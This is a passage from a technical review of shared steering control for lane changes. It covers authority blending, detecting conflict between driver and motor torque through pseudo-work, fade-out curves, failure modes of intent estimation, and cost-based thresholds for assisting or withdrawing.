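With a 3.5 m lane and a steady speed, staying in the old lane for six seconds gives an agreement cost of 73.5. A minimum-jerk lane change reduces it to about 29 if it takes six seconds and about 19 if it takes four. However, shortening the manoeuvre from six seconds to four raises the sideways part of the jerk cost from 1.1 to 8.6, so the choice of path depends on how the different parts of the cost are weighted. The planner starts from the car's current sideways position, speed and acceleration, which avoids the lag that arises when a path doesn't account for what the driver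 has already done.

HOCD then blends the two steering commands:

δ = g × δ_system + (1 − g) × δ_driver

Each δ is a front-wheel angle, and g is the system's share. This is the weighted average used in indirect shared control, so a real car would need steer-by-wire to implement it.

A neural network chooses g in every control cycle. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The training used a simulated driver whose reaction delay was 0.2 seconds when concentrating, 0.3 seconds normally and 0.5 seconds when distracted. The reward penalised leaving the path, abrupt movements and collisions, and it included a term for conflict:

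conflict reward = −(|δ − δ_driver| + |s − g|)

The driver-state score s is higher when the driver is more distracted. The first part penalises the system for steering differently from the driver, and the second rewards it for taking a larger share of control when the driver is more distracted.

The second part probably dominates. By the blending equation, |δ − δ_driver| equals g × |δ_system − δ_driver|. If the two commands differ by 0.1 radians (nearly 6° at the front wheels) and s is 0.5, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 improves the first part by 0.01 but worsens the second by 0.1. The conflict reward therefore mostly pushes g towards s, whichever way the driver is steering. This fits the results, in which g settled at about 0.2 for a concentrating driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 0.8 for a distracted one. The network also learned some timing, such as reducing its share as the driver entered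 a bend and then increasing it again.

Seven people aged 22 to 27 then tried HOCD with a gaming steering wheel while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers compared HOCD with manual driving, a fixed share of control and a share set by a formula. The table gives the averages. Lower is better in every row except satisfaction.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed share | Formula | HOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
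| Deviation from the path | 22.5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Driver's steering effort | 9.4 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Reaction time in a side task | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Conflict | – | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 4) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Compared with manual driving, HOCD reduced deviation from the path by 57% and steering effort by 35%. The other two methods also kept the car closer to the path, but drivers steered considerably more than they did without help. A poorly chosen share of the steering can evidently add to the driver's work.

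The conflict result is the average difference between the driver's steering and the car's. That difference is also the first part of the conflict reward used to train HOCD, so the test is not fully independent of the training. The first row, called "safety", adds the car's sideways and angular deviations from a path and does not measure how close the car came to a collision.

In one demonstration, the driver signals left to overtake without noticing a hazard in the left lane. HOCD first reduces its share of control to follow the driver's intention. When it detects the hazard, it plans a path into the right lane instead and sharply increases its share, and the car avoids the hazard. In a steer-by-wire car, the driver could not simply overpower the motor to stop this maneuver.

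HOCD avoids most of the errors of a learned intent model because drivers declare their intention, but it depends on them signalling in good time. Wang and colleagues suggest adding intention recognition from brain or other physiological signals.

### When the driver's behaviour is uncertain

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) models a driver who switches unpredictably between two hidden modes, one for when the task feels easy and one for when it feels hard. The system can only estimate the current mode, so the controller is designed to remain stable when that estimate is wrong.

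The controller shares control of the car's speed but not its steering. It adds its own acceleration to the driver's to open a gap in the next lane, and the lane change counts as complete when the gaps ahead and behind are long enough. In a simulation in which the car ahead in the target lane braked and then sped up again, the lane change took 7.51 seconds with the driver alone and 4.59 seconds with the controller.

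In producing the faster result, the system supplied about three-quarters of the combined control effort and at times pushed strongly against the driver. A second version that penalised the system's own effort took 5.98 seconds, with smoother acceleration and less opposition to the driver. In a replay of a recorded lane change from real traffic, this version reduced the time from 6.17 to 5.08 seconds. All the drivers in these tests were mathematical models.

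A system like this could use the early, ambiguous signs of a lane change. After a mirror glance, it could adjust the speed slightly to open a gap, which would do little harm if the driver then stayed in the lane.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, consider the whole range of possible behaviours instead of picking the most likely one. Before the task starts, the software calculates how people who reason to different depths would act. The simplest modelled person ignores the robot, and more sophisticated ones respond to what they expect it to do. During the task, the robot compares what happens with each model's predictions and updates each model's probability, giving less weight to older evidence. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the models.

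In simulation, this approach scored better on the robot's control objective over the whole task than acting on the most likely behaviour or averaging the best responses to each possible behaviour. The tests used simulated people, a standard control problem and a robot arm, not a car.

The method would need changes for steering. In these tests, the person and the robot share a goal, and the uncertainty is about how the person will pursue it. In a lane change, the goal is uncertain, and averaging goals can be dangerous. Suppose the intent estimate for a lane change is 0.6, and the motor uses it to weight the centres of the old and new lanes. Its target would be 2.1 m from the old lane centre, 35 cm past the lane line, so the car would straddle both lanes for as long as the estimate stayed there. Reducing the torque until the estimate becomes clearer would leave the driver to choose the lane.

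## Detecting that driver and system are steering against each other

Yan and colleagues' controller turns the motor down when the driver and the motor seem to be following different paths. It needs evidence of disagreement that does not come from the intent network, because the network's output looks the same before a real lane change as when it mistakes a glance and a slight drift for one. The mistake can also last, because the motor's movements affect the network's readings.

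Models of how people steer can also fail under shared control. Mai, Julius and Mishra (2024) studied a setup in which a controller steers the vehicle and uses the human's steering only as information. People steered differently in this setup, and a standard model that predicts ordinary steering well no longer predicted theirs.

Driver torque can provide a separate check on the network's prediction, since it isn't one of the network's six inputs. A driver who wants to stay in lane will push back if the motor starts to steer out of it, and the torque sensor registers the push whatever the network has predicted.

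### Opposite torques

The simplest way to detect conflict is to multiply driver torque by assistance torque. A negative product means the two act in opposite directions. George and colleagues measured conflict this way, counting only torques above 0.2 Nm. After each drive, their 24 participants rated how well the car had understood their intentions, and they gave lower ratings when there was more conflict. The automation followed a recorded path and could not adapt to any of them, so drivers can apparently feel that a car understands their intentions just because it rarely steers against them.

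Driver and system can apply opposite torques even when they intend the same maneuver. For example, a driver who welcomes a lane change but wants it to be slower pushes against the motor. The product of the two torques also doesn't show which is larger. A driver torque of +2 Nm and a motor torque of −1 Nm give −2, as do +1 Nm and −2 Nm, although the combined torques act in opposite directions.

### Pseudo-work

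Nishimura and colleagues addressed the question of who is prevailing by comparing each torque with the car's sideways motion. They call the result pseudo-work:

PW_driver = (1/ΔT) × ∫ T_driver × v_y dt

PW_assist = (1/ΔT) × ∫ T_assist × v_y dt

Here v_y is the car's sideways speed, and the integrals cover the last ΔT seconds. The result is called "pseudo-work" because it uses the car's sideways speed, whereas true work would use the speed at which the steering wheel turns. It is positive when a torque acts in the direction of the car's sideways motion and negative when it acts against that motion.

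In the six-second lane change used earlier, the car moves about 0.31 m sideways between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the driver starts to steer. Suppose the driver applies +2 Nm during this second while the motor, still aiming for the old lane, applies −1 Nm. With a one-second window, the driver's pseudo-work is +0.62 and the motor's is −0.31, because the car is moving in the direction the driver is steering and against the motor.

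Two thresholds sort these values into four cooperative states. Ideally both would be zero, but Nishimura and colleagues set them at −0.2 for the driver and −0.1 for the motor so that sensor noise would not cause false judgements.

| | PW_assist at or above −0.1 | PW_assist below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **PW_driver at or above −0.2** | Driver-led cooperative | Driver-led uncooperative |
| **PW_driver below −0.2** | System-led | Passive |

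The example is driver-led and uncooperative. In the passive state, the car moves sideways against both torques, which can happen briefly because of its momentum or the self-aligning torque from the tyres.

The "driver-led" label also covers a car that is steering itself, because a driver with no hands on the wheel has a pseudo-work of about zero, which is above −0.2. In *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, Wada (2019) revised the scheme so that the driver leads only when their pseudo-work reaches a positive threshold, and small values fall into a dead zone.

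A different problem arises in the second half of a lane change, when the car is still moving left but the driver is steering right to straighten it. Between four and five seconds into the same manoeuvre, the car moves 0.58 m to the left, so a driver torque of −0.5 Nm gives a pseudo-work of −0.29. The method then classes the car as system-led or passive, although the driver is carrying out the lane change as intended.

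### Guided or resisting

In the system-led state, the driver may be letting the motor guide the wheel, or may be resisting it and losing. Nishimura and colleagues distinguish these cases in theory by the pseudo-work of the driver's muscles, which is zero or positive when the driver is being guided and negative when the driver is resisting.

A torque sensor cannot measure muscle activity. Suppose it reads −0.3 Nm while the motor turns the wheel left and the car moves left at 1 m/s. The driver could be pushing back, or the motor could be dragging the driver's relaxed arms round. The pseudo-work is −0.3 in both cases. Wada mentions this problem again in the 2019 version.

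Detecting the conflict matters most in a false lane change, where the motor is steering out of the lane and a resisting driver urgently needs it to stop. Nishimura and colleagues focused on missed lane changes, in which the driver leads and the motor resists. They left the switch from system-led to driver-led steering for later work.

### Weakening the motor, then changing its target

When the state is driver-led and uncooperative, their controller lowers the authority gain along an S-shaped curve, reducing it more the harder the motor has been working against the car's motion. They chose the curve's steepness by trial and error so that the gain reaches its minimum around the middle of the lane change. In the other states, the gain stays at its full value.

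If the gain falls to 30% of its full value or below, the controller infers that the driver wants to change lanes and shifts its target by one lane width in the direction the car is moving. A sudden 3 m jump in the target would normally jolt the steering wheel, but the motor is weak at that moment and regains its strength gradually. In the recorded lane changes, the motor opposed the driver at the start, then faded, and pushed in the driver's direction during the second half.

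The controller infers the driver's intent from the steering conflict without a learned model, but only after the motor has resisted the driver for a while. It also assumes that the driver is opposing the motor deliberately. A driver slumped against the wheel could hold the car in a leftward drift against the motor and might eventually move the controller's target into the next lane.

### Five drivers in each scenario

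Nishimura and colleagues tested the controller in a desktop simulator with a fixed speed of 60 km/h on a straight road with two 3 m lanes. In one scenario, drivers overtook three single cars. In the other, they overtook six groups of three cars, which kept them in the right-hand lane for longer. Five men aged 22 or 23 drove each scenario without assistance, with the pseudo-work method, and with a system that changed its target lane according to the time to line crossing:

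time to line crossing = distance to the lane line / sideways speed

This system switched to the next lane when the time fell below 1.5 seconds. In a smooth six-second lane change, that happens about 1.9 seconds after the driver starts to steer, regardless of lane width. The table gives average results. Lane-keeping error is the root-mean-square distance from the lane centre, measured on straight stretches between lane changes.

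| Measure | No assistance | Pseudo-work | Time to line crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping error, single cars | 0.35 m | 0.22 m | 0.11 m |
| Lane-keeping error, groups | 0.34 m | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| Peak driver torque, single cars | 1.42 Nm | 1.52 Nm | 1.55 Nm |
| Peak driver torque, groups | 1.80 Nm | 2.30 Nm | 2.21 Nm |

Both systems kept the car closer to the lane centre than unaided driving did, and the simpler one did better in the first scenario. Neither changed drivers' peak torque much when they overtook single cars. When they overtook groups of cars, their peak torque was 28% higher with the pseudo-work method than without assistance. The paper concludes that the assistance did not significantly affect driver torque, but with only five drivers and a standard deviation of about 1 Nm, the test could easily have missed a real increase.

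The methods differed more clearly in the motor's torque, which changed sharply with the time-to-line-crossing method when the target switched lanes. Nishimura and colleagues argue that this is a problem if the driver then decides not to change lanes. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to that method, though, because the Delft system that used it followed a smooth path between the lanes instead of jumping from one to the other.

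Time to line crossing depends only on how the car moves, so a dozing driver who drifts quickly enough also triggers the switch. Pseudo-work takes the torques into account, but the study did not include sensor noise or bends, and it measured driver torque with a laboratory sensor between the wheel and the shaft.

### When the car isn't moving sideways

Pseudo-work fails to detect a conflict when the two torques cancel out. Suppose the network wrongly predicts a lane change, and the motor pushes left with 1 Nm while an alert driver holds the wheel straight with 1 Nm to the right. The car stays in its lane with zero sideways speed, so both pseudo-works are zero. By Nishimura and colleagues' definitions, this is driver-led cooperation.

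Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the rate at which the angular error changes instead of the sideways speed. The angular error is the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the point it is aiming for on the planned path. If the path bends into the next lane while the car goes straight, this angle grows even though the car does not move sideways.

For example, the path might last six seconds at 70 km/h, with a target point 0.7 seconds ahead, as in the Delft design. If the driver holds the car straight, the angle grows from about 0.2° to 2.1° after one second and 6° after two. If the driver and system each apply 1 Nm, the difference between the two modified pseudo-works is about 0.07 after one second and 0.14 after two.

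The controller detects a disagreement when two conditions hold:

T_full × T_driver < 0

|PW_full − PW_driver| > δ

PW_full and PW_driver are the modified pseudo-works, averaged over one second, and δ is a threshold whose value Yan and colleagues do not state. The second condition lets the driver and the motor push gently against each other without setting off the check.

The check uses T_full, the torque before the authority gain scales it, because the gain drops after a disagreement. If the check used the torque that the motor applied, the evidence of a disagreement would disappear as that torque faded, and the torque would return while the driver was still resisting.

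The modified measure misses steady disagreement, because both pseudo-works fall to zero when the angle stops changing. For example, it does not detect a driver who steadily holds the car 30 cm from the lane centre against a constant pull.

### How quickly the motor gives way

After detecting a disagreement, the controller reduces the gain according to

g = (g_start / 2) × (1 − tanh[4 × (t − 1)])

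where t is the time in seconds since detection and g_start is the gain at that moment. The table starts from full gain at 70 km/h, or about 19 m per second.

| Time since detection | Authority gain | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.98 | 10 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.50 | 19 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.02 | 29 m |

The curve avoids a sudden change at the wheel, but the driver notices almost nothing for the first half-second. Over the whole fade-out, the motor pushes about as much in total as it would in one second at full strength.

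Detection takes time because the one-second window still contains readings from before the conflict. The controller detects a steady conflict after half a second if the conflict is strong enough to reach twice the threshold once it fills the window, and after nearly a full second if it only just exceeds the threshold. The motor therefore falls to half strength 1.5 to 2 seconds after the driver starts to push back, by which time the car has traveled 29 to 39 m. Its strength becomes negligible half a second later.

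The clock restarts whenever the result of the check changes. If the result flickered between agreement and disagreement every half-second, the gain would drop by only about 2% each time, and the motor would stay close to full strength for several seconds. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that noise does not cross it, which again delays detection.

### A false lane change that the system cancelled

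Yan and colleagues show one recording of this process working. A participant was driving with strong torque and an eight-second path when the network wrongly predicted a lane change, and the motor began to guide the car towards the next lane. As the planned path moved away from the lane the driver was holding, the two pseudo-works grew until the check detected a disagreement. The gain then faded, leaving the steering to the driver.

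When the gain was close to zero, the controller planned a new path along the centre of the car's current lane. The motor and the driver were then no longer steering against each other, so the gain rose back to 1 along a similar curve, and the drive continued normally. Yan and colleagues report that the system adjusted the gain correctly every time it detected a disagreement during the experiment, but this leaves out any disagreements it failed to detect.

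Returning to the current lane works well when the network wrongly detects a lane change, but less well when it misses one. If it misses a move to the left, the new path leads back to the lane the driver is leaving. The driver keeps steering against it, so the gain should stay low until the car crosses the line and the driver's chosen lane becomes the current one. Nishimura and colleagues' controller instead treats resistance as a request to change lanes, which suits a missed lane change better.

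### Torque thresholds

Many systems use a simpler check and treat the driver as taking over when driver torque exceeds a fixed value. This can be much faster than pseudo-work because it needs no averaging over a second. Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues, writing for the steering supplier JTEKT, describe how to detect hands on the wheel using only the sensors in ordinary power steering. They estimate driver torque with a model, then apply a threshold and a transition time.

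Choosing the threshold is difficult. In Nishimura and colleagues' unassisted runs, the root-mean-square driver torque during lane changes was about 0.6 Nm, and the average peak was 1.4 to 1.8 Nm. Ordinary steering would therefore easily exceed the 0.2 Nm threshold used in George and colleagues' simulator. With a threshold of 2 Nm, drivers would have to push harder than most lane changes require before the motor yielded.

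A low threshold already causes problems for drivers. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023) includes interviews with Tesla users who had switched the automation off by accident. Some had turned the wheel slightly too hard while showing the car that they were holding it. One warned that the automation disengages if the car jerks the wheel while the driver's hands are on it. Another sometimes avoided this by keeping a hand hovering above the wheel during turns, which makes it harder to take over quickly.

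*False positive request detection* (Liu, Yamamoto and Bao, 2025), a patent assigned to Toyota, describes a method for recognising false requests to disengage, based partly on whether the road wheels are turning faster than a set limit. The limit presumably catches torque readings that come from the motor's own rapid steering.

Low torque is ambiguous too. According to *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023), systems that infer contact from torque often warn drivers to hold the wheel when they are already holding it lightly. The paper instead uses a capacitance sensor, which detects touch without force. This can rule out a takeover when nobody is touching the wheel, but it cannot show which way the driver wants to go.

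A single threshold also suits some drivers better than others. *Adaptive Design of Driver Steering Override Characteristics for LKAS* (2019) gives fixed settings as a main reason for the low acceptance of lane-keeping assistance and proposes adapting the override to the driver. *Driver Steering Override for Lane-Keeping Aid Using Computer-Aided Engineering* compares Volvo's production method with a concept that combines steering torque with information about the road and the car and adapts how strongly the system intervenes. In car tests and simulation, the override method affected how much benefit the lane keeping provided.

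Another option is to let the driver steer over the automation without switching it off. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues propose a power-steering control for this in *Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*. The driver holds the wheel, steers and lets go, and can feel through it where the automation is heading.

### When the driver may be the one who is wrong

All these checks can show that the driver and the system disagree, but not which is right. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) describes a driver who wants to overtake while the system steers to stay in the lane because another vehicle is in the driver's blind spot. The torques look the same as in a missed lane change, but here the motor's resistance is useful. The study caps the motor at 5 Nm so that the driver can still override it, although this limit is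 roughly three times the average peak torque in Nishimura and colleagues' unassisted lane changes.

Some designs settle the disagreement by judging the driver's condition. In a test in *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020), a driver tried to change lanes without notifying the controller. For the first five seconds, the monitoring unit classed the driver as distracted or tired, and the system used its maximum assistance to prevent the lane change. Driver monitoring can be wrong, and if it classes an alert driver as distracted, the motor will resist a deliberate lane change at full strength.

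## What happens on the road when the intent estimate is wrong

The driver feels a wrong intent estimate as torque on the steering wheel. The harm depends on what the driver is trying to do and how firmly they hold the wheel. The table assumes a controller like Yan and colleagues', which steers towards a planned path and fades its torque after detecting a disagreement with the driver.

| Error | What the driver is doing | What the motor does | What ends it |
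|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lane change | Moving into the next lane | Pulls back towards the old lane | The motor fades, or the car crosses the line |
| False lane change | Staying in the lane | Steers towards the next lane | The driver pushes back and the motor fades |
| Wrong time or pace | Changing lanes later or more gently than planned | Pushes too early or too hard | The driver pushes back, or the car reaches the new lane |
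| Swerve read as drift | Avoiding an obstacle | Pulls back towards the obstacle | The driver overpowers the motor |
| Slip read as intent | Dozing, or jerking the wheel by accident | Helps the movement or gives way to it | The driver notices |

Researchers have reproduced missed lane changes in simulators many times, but so far they have mostly only reasoned about the worst kind of false lane change, in which a relaxed driver lets the motor steer. The timelines below are calculated for overtaking at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), with 3.5 m lanes and a car 1.8 m wide.

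### A missed lane change

Suppose the driver steers left to overtake while the network still predicts lane keeping. The driver pushes hard enough to follow the same six-second path as without assistance, and the controller detects the conflict after one second.

| Time | Distance travelled | Distance moved sideways | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | Full strength, towards the old lane |
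| 1 s | 19 m | 0.10 m | Still at full strength; conflict detected |
| 2 s | 39 m | 0.68 m | Half strength |
| 2.5 s | 49 m | 1.18 m | Almost off |
| 3 s | 58 m | 1.75 m | Can start to aim for the new lane |
| 5 s | 97 m | 3.40 m | Full strength, towards the new lane |

The motor resists while the driver is starting the manoeuvre, and returns to full strength when the car has 10 cm left to move.

The wheel first feels heavy, then quickly becomes light as the authority gain falls from 88% to 12% between 1.75 and 2.25 seconds. A driver pushing with 2 Nm against a 1 Nm motor who does not ease off in that half-second would turn the wheel about two-thirds further, just as the side of the car reaches the lane line. Most drivers would feel the change and adjust, but probably not perfectly.

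Recordings from Nishimura and colleagues loosely fit this account. Their controller detected a conflict when the car began to move sideways and lowered the gain a few seconds later, and some drivers pushed slightly harder in the meantime. When drivers overtook groups of cars, the average peak steering-wheel angle was 13.3° with assistance and 10.7° without. The researchers considered the difference too small to matter physically, and with five drivers it could also be due to chance.

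Without a fade-out, the conflict lasts for the whole manoeuvre. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* simulated this conflict with a model of a driver's body and a motor limited to 5 Nm. The simulated driver completed the overtaking manoeuvre, but the car strayed up to 0.64 m from the intended path, compared with 0.25 m when driver and motor agreed. The paper attributes the 0.64 m to a relaxed driver in one passage and a tense driver in another. For the relaxed driver, the peak force on the right hand was 30 N with the conflict and 4 N without it.

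Torque News describes a class-action lawsuit alleging that Subaru's lane keeping corrects the steering when drivers try to change lanes, though the allegation does not show how often this happens. Drivers can meet the same resistance without fully leaving their lane. BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?* describes lane keeping that steers unexpectedly as a driver passes a cyclist, and argues that a considerate driver would have left enough room to override it.

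### A false lane change

Suppose the same driver looks left, sees a car alongside and decides to wait. The car drifts slightly during the glance, and the network predicts a lane change. Yan and colleagues' controller does not check whether the next lane is free before it starts to steer.

If the driver is alert and holds the wheel straight, the controller eventually reduces the motor's torque. If the driver is relaxed and the gain is 1, the motor can steer the car along the planned six-second path by itself.

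| Time | Distance travelled | Distance moved sideways | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 19 m | 0.12 m | Within normal wandering |
| 2.1 s | 41 m | 0.85 m | Side of the car reaches the line |
| 2.9 s | 57 m | 1.70 m | Contact with a car in the middle of the next lane |

The driver has little time to notice. Suppose they steer back sharply enough to accelerate the car to the right at 2 m/s². The car goes 7 cm over the line if the correction takes effect after 2 seconds, and 63 cm over, within about 20 cm of the other car, if it takes effect after 2.5 seconds. Both figures are optimistic, because the motor is still pushing left and a car takes time to respond to the wheel.

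Experiments show that drivers cannot always correct unnecessary steering interventions. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues triggered one at 100 km/h in a simulator for *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, and 20 of the 30 drivers left their lane. The steering motor applied up to 9.9 Nm because the system was designed to avoid collisions, so a lane-change system should be much easier to resist.

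### How a false estimate can confirm itself

When the driver is relaxed, the motor's movements reinforce the wrong intent estimate because they change the network's inputs as a real lane change would.

The slight drag of relaxed arms on the wheel may never reach the threshold of the separate disagreement check. If it doesn't, the gain stays at 1 until the car is in the next lane.

Suppose a glance has raised the probability of a lane change to 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The wheel then turns 3° to the left, which is ten times as likely in a lane change as in lane keeping when people drive without assistance. A model trained on unassisted driving raises the odds to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if the driver was relaxed, the motor would have turned the wheel whether or not the driver intended to change lanes. The movement is therefore almost no evidence of intent, and the probability should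 stay near 0.6.

If a driver doesn't resist, that is also only weak evidence that they want the lane change. If 95% of drivers who want it let the wheel turn for the first second, and 50% of those who don't want it do the same, the odds should rise only to about 2.9 to 1, a probability of 0.74.

*Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator experiment in which 18 people made double lane changes, sometimes while adding numbers. When distracted, they tended to loosen their grip and follow guidance of a fixed strength. With this guidance, they finished the manoeuvre in 8.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 seconds unaided. The change in grip was small and the guidance was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show that distracted people would follow incorrect guidance into the wrong lane.

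There is also evidence against the loop. Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, surprised 40 simulator drivers with automatic steering just before a collision. Most gripped the wheel hard or steered against it, and most did not realise afterwards that the system had intervened. More of them held the wheel loosely on a later drive, after the researchers told them to. Sudden torque therefore seems to provoke resistance even in drivers who are unaware of it. A six-second lane change starts much more gently and may not provoke the same reflex, but that remains to be tested.

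The error could also spread through training data. If the motor carries a relaxed driver over the line, the labeling software records a lane change. Retraining the model on such drives would teach it that a glance and a slight drift lead to a lane change, which would make the same mistake more likely.

### The right manoeuvre at the wrong time or pace

A correct estimate can come too early. A driver who is waiting for a car to pass before moving left intends to change lanes, but not yet. If the motor starts steering left immediately, the driver holds the wheel, the motor fades and the controller plans a path back along the old lane. This could take about three seconds, and the motor needs one or two more to regain its strength. If the driver pulls out five seconds after the false start, lane keeping is back at full strength and the system misses the lane change.

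The motor can also move at the wrong pace. In one simulation in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, the driver and the motor were both overtaking, but the motor steered more aggressively. It reached its 5 Nm limit even though both were heading for the same lane. The car stayed closer to the intended path than in any other condition, with a peak error of 0.11 m for a relaxed driver and 0.19 m for a tense one, so a test that measured only the car's position would rate this motor as the best. But the load on the tense driver's shoulder, added up over 20 seconds, was about three times as high as when the driver and the motor agreed on the path.

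A driver may also change their mind halfway through a manoeuvre, for example on spotting a motorcycle. In a robot navigation experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys steered towards a target through brain implants, and the target jumped to a new place during the movement. They reached the new target in 67.4% of trials with shared control and 79.7% without it. The paper suggests that the intent estimate had often settled on the old target, so the assistance could override the monkey's late steering. In the same way, a steering motor could resist a driver who tries to return to the old lane halfway through a lane change.

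### A swerve read as drift

A driver who swerves round an obstacle and a driver who drifts out of the lane both approach the lane line without signalling. A lane-keeping system that ignores the obstacle pulls both back. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) lists this as a known drawback of haptic guidance, and car owners complain about it. One complaint in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* (Deylen, Terrell and colleagues) is that the car will "actively try to drive you into obstacles".

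Yan and colleagues did not include emergencies in their experiment. Instead, they reasoned about four situations, defined by whether the lane-change assistance is active and whether the controller has detected a disagreement.

| Lane-change assistance | Disagreement detected? | Expected effect, according to Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | A strong motor slightly raises the risk of collision; a weak one may not |
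| Off | Yes | The motor resists at first, then hands over smoothly |
| On | No | The motor helps the driver turn faster and keep further from the obstacle |
| On | Yes | The motor helps at first, then hands over safely |

They conclude that the system can handle emergency avoidance, though they accept that it may slightly raise or lower the risk. That conclusion assumes a lot. For example, a driver on a wet road, where stopping from 70 km/h takes about 40 m, might start to swerve 1.5 seconds before reaching a dropped load. The car would then have to move about 2 m sideways.

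If the assistance is wrong, the motor at first pulls towards the load. Even if the controller detects the conflict instantly, the motor takes about 1.5 seconds to fade out, so the handover is smooth but finishes as the car reaches the load. If the controller doesn't detect the conflict, the motor resists the driver throughout. Yan and colleagues accept that a strong motor is a risk in that case, but the setting they judged best overall was a strong one.

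Even if the network recognises the swerve as a lane change, the planner produces an ordinary lane-change path. After 1.5 seconds, the six-second path has moved 0.36 m sideways and the four-second path 0.96 m. Both are well short of 2 m, so the motor soon holds the driver back. The network also doesn't indicate direction, so if a driver swerves onto the hard shoulder, the motor could steer the opposite way, towards the next lane.

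For this case, Yan and colleagues cite, among other work, Mulder and Abbink's *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers* (2011), which concerns support for the evasive manoeuvre itself. A planner of ordinary lane changes does not provide that support.

An experiment on a Renault simulator gave more reassuring results for weak motors. In *Lateral control assistance and driver behavior in emergency situations*, Mas, Merienne and Kemeny (2011) hid a parked truck behind trees at the end of a bend. All 27 drivers avoided it, including those whose lane keeping resisted with up to about 2 Nm, although one driver with lane keeping then lost control and left the road. Because of the bend, drivers needed only a small steering movement to avoid the truck.

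The study also found that drivers with lane keeping based their first steering movement more on where the truck was when they saw it, and less on where the movement would take them. Mas and colleagues suspect this came from getting used to the assistance, since the difference appeared before the car had moved far enough for the motor to resist much. If they are right, a faster fade-out would not remove the effect.

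A system that detects the obstacle can avoid the mistake. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes a production system that, when the driver steers to avoid a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, adds steering in the same direction. It works at roughly 40 to 85 km/h.

### A slip read as intent

The opposite mistake is to treat an unintended drift as a deliberate lane change. If a driver dozes off with the car pointing 1° to the left, the car drifts sideways at about 0.34 m per second, and its side reaches the line after 2.5 seconds. A network may correctly predict the crossing, but if the system takes that as intent, it starts a lane change. The driver applies almost no torque, so the controller detects no disagreement, and the motor moves the car sideways at up to 1.1 m per second, about three times as fast as the drift. On an ordinary two-way road, this could take the car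 into oncoming traffic.

A startled jerk of the wheel can make the system give way just when the driver needs its help. Under the traded control in George and colleagues' simulator, for example, a jerk would switch the motor off for more than a second. If the jerk leaves the car pointing 2° to the left, its side reaches the line 1.25 seconds later, when the motor would barely have started to come back on.

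Reflexes cause the same problem when the automation is right. In a test-track experiment by Hesse and colleagues, the car steered automatically round an obstacle at 50 km/h. When drivers could overpower the motor, all 15 hit the obstacle. When a steer-by-wire system ignored their steering for half a second, 14 of 15 avoided it. When the researchers triggered the same kind of manoeuvre needlessly at 30 km/h, all 15 drivers who could overpower the motor kept control, and all 15 whose steering the car ignored left the lane. Letting drivers overpower the motor therefore lets them correct its mistakes, but it also lets their reflexes block a manoeuvre they need.

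### When to help, resist or let go

How sure the system should be before it acts depends on how much each mistake costs. Call the probability that the driver intends a lane change p, the cost of a false lane change C_false, and the cost of a missed one C_missed. If the motor starts a lane change, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it continues lane keeping, it is wrong with probability p. The expected costs are

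cost of helping = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of lane keeping = p × C_missed

Helping is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If falsely detecting a lane change is nine times as harmful as missing one, the probability threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally harmful.

The motor can also withdraw its torque and leave the steering to the driver. This has a cost, C_off, because the driver loses assistance for a few seconds. For simplicity, suppose C_off is 0.2 whatever the driver intends, C_missed is 1 and C_false is 9. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

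| Probability of a lane change | Lane keeping | Withdrawing | Helping with a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.20 | 8.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 3.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.20** | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | **0.09** |

Withdrawing is the cheapest choice when

C_off / C_missed < p < 1 − C_off / C_false

which here means between 0.2 and about 0.98. The range disappears if C_off reaches C_false × C_missed / (C_false + C_missed), or 0.9 in this example.

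Reaching the two limits takes very different amounts of evidence. If one second in a hundred precedes a lane change, as in the earlier motorway example, withdrawing is justified only when the signals are about 25 times as likely before a lane change as during lane keeping. Helping is justified only when they are about 4,400 times as likely. A mirror glance with some steering might be enough for withdrawing, but helping probably requires something as explicit as a turn signal. Both figures assume that the probabilities are calibrated.

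The harm an error can do changes from moment to moment, so fixed thresholds are a compromise. A car alongside makes a false lane change far more dangerous and raises the threshold for helping. An obstacle ahead makes resisting the driver more dangerous. If C_missed rises to 50, withdrawing becomes the best choice at a probability of only 0.004, so the motor should withdraw as soon as the car detects the obstacle, before the driver has steered.

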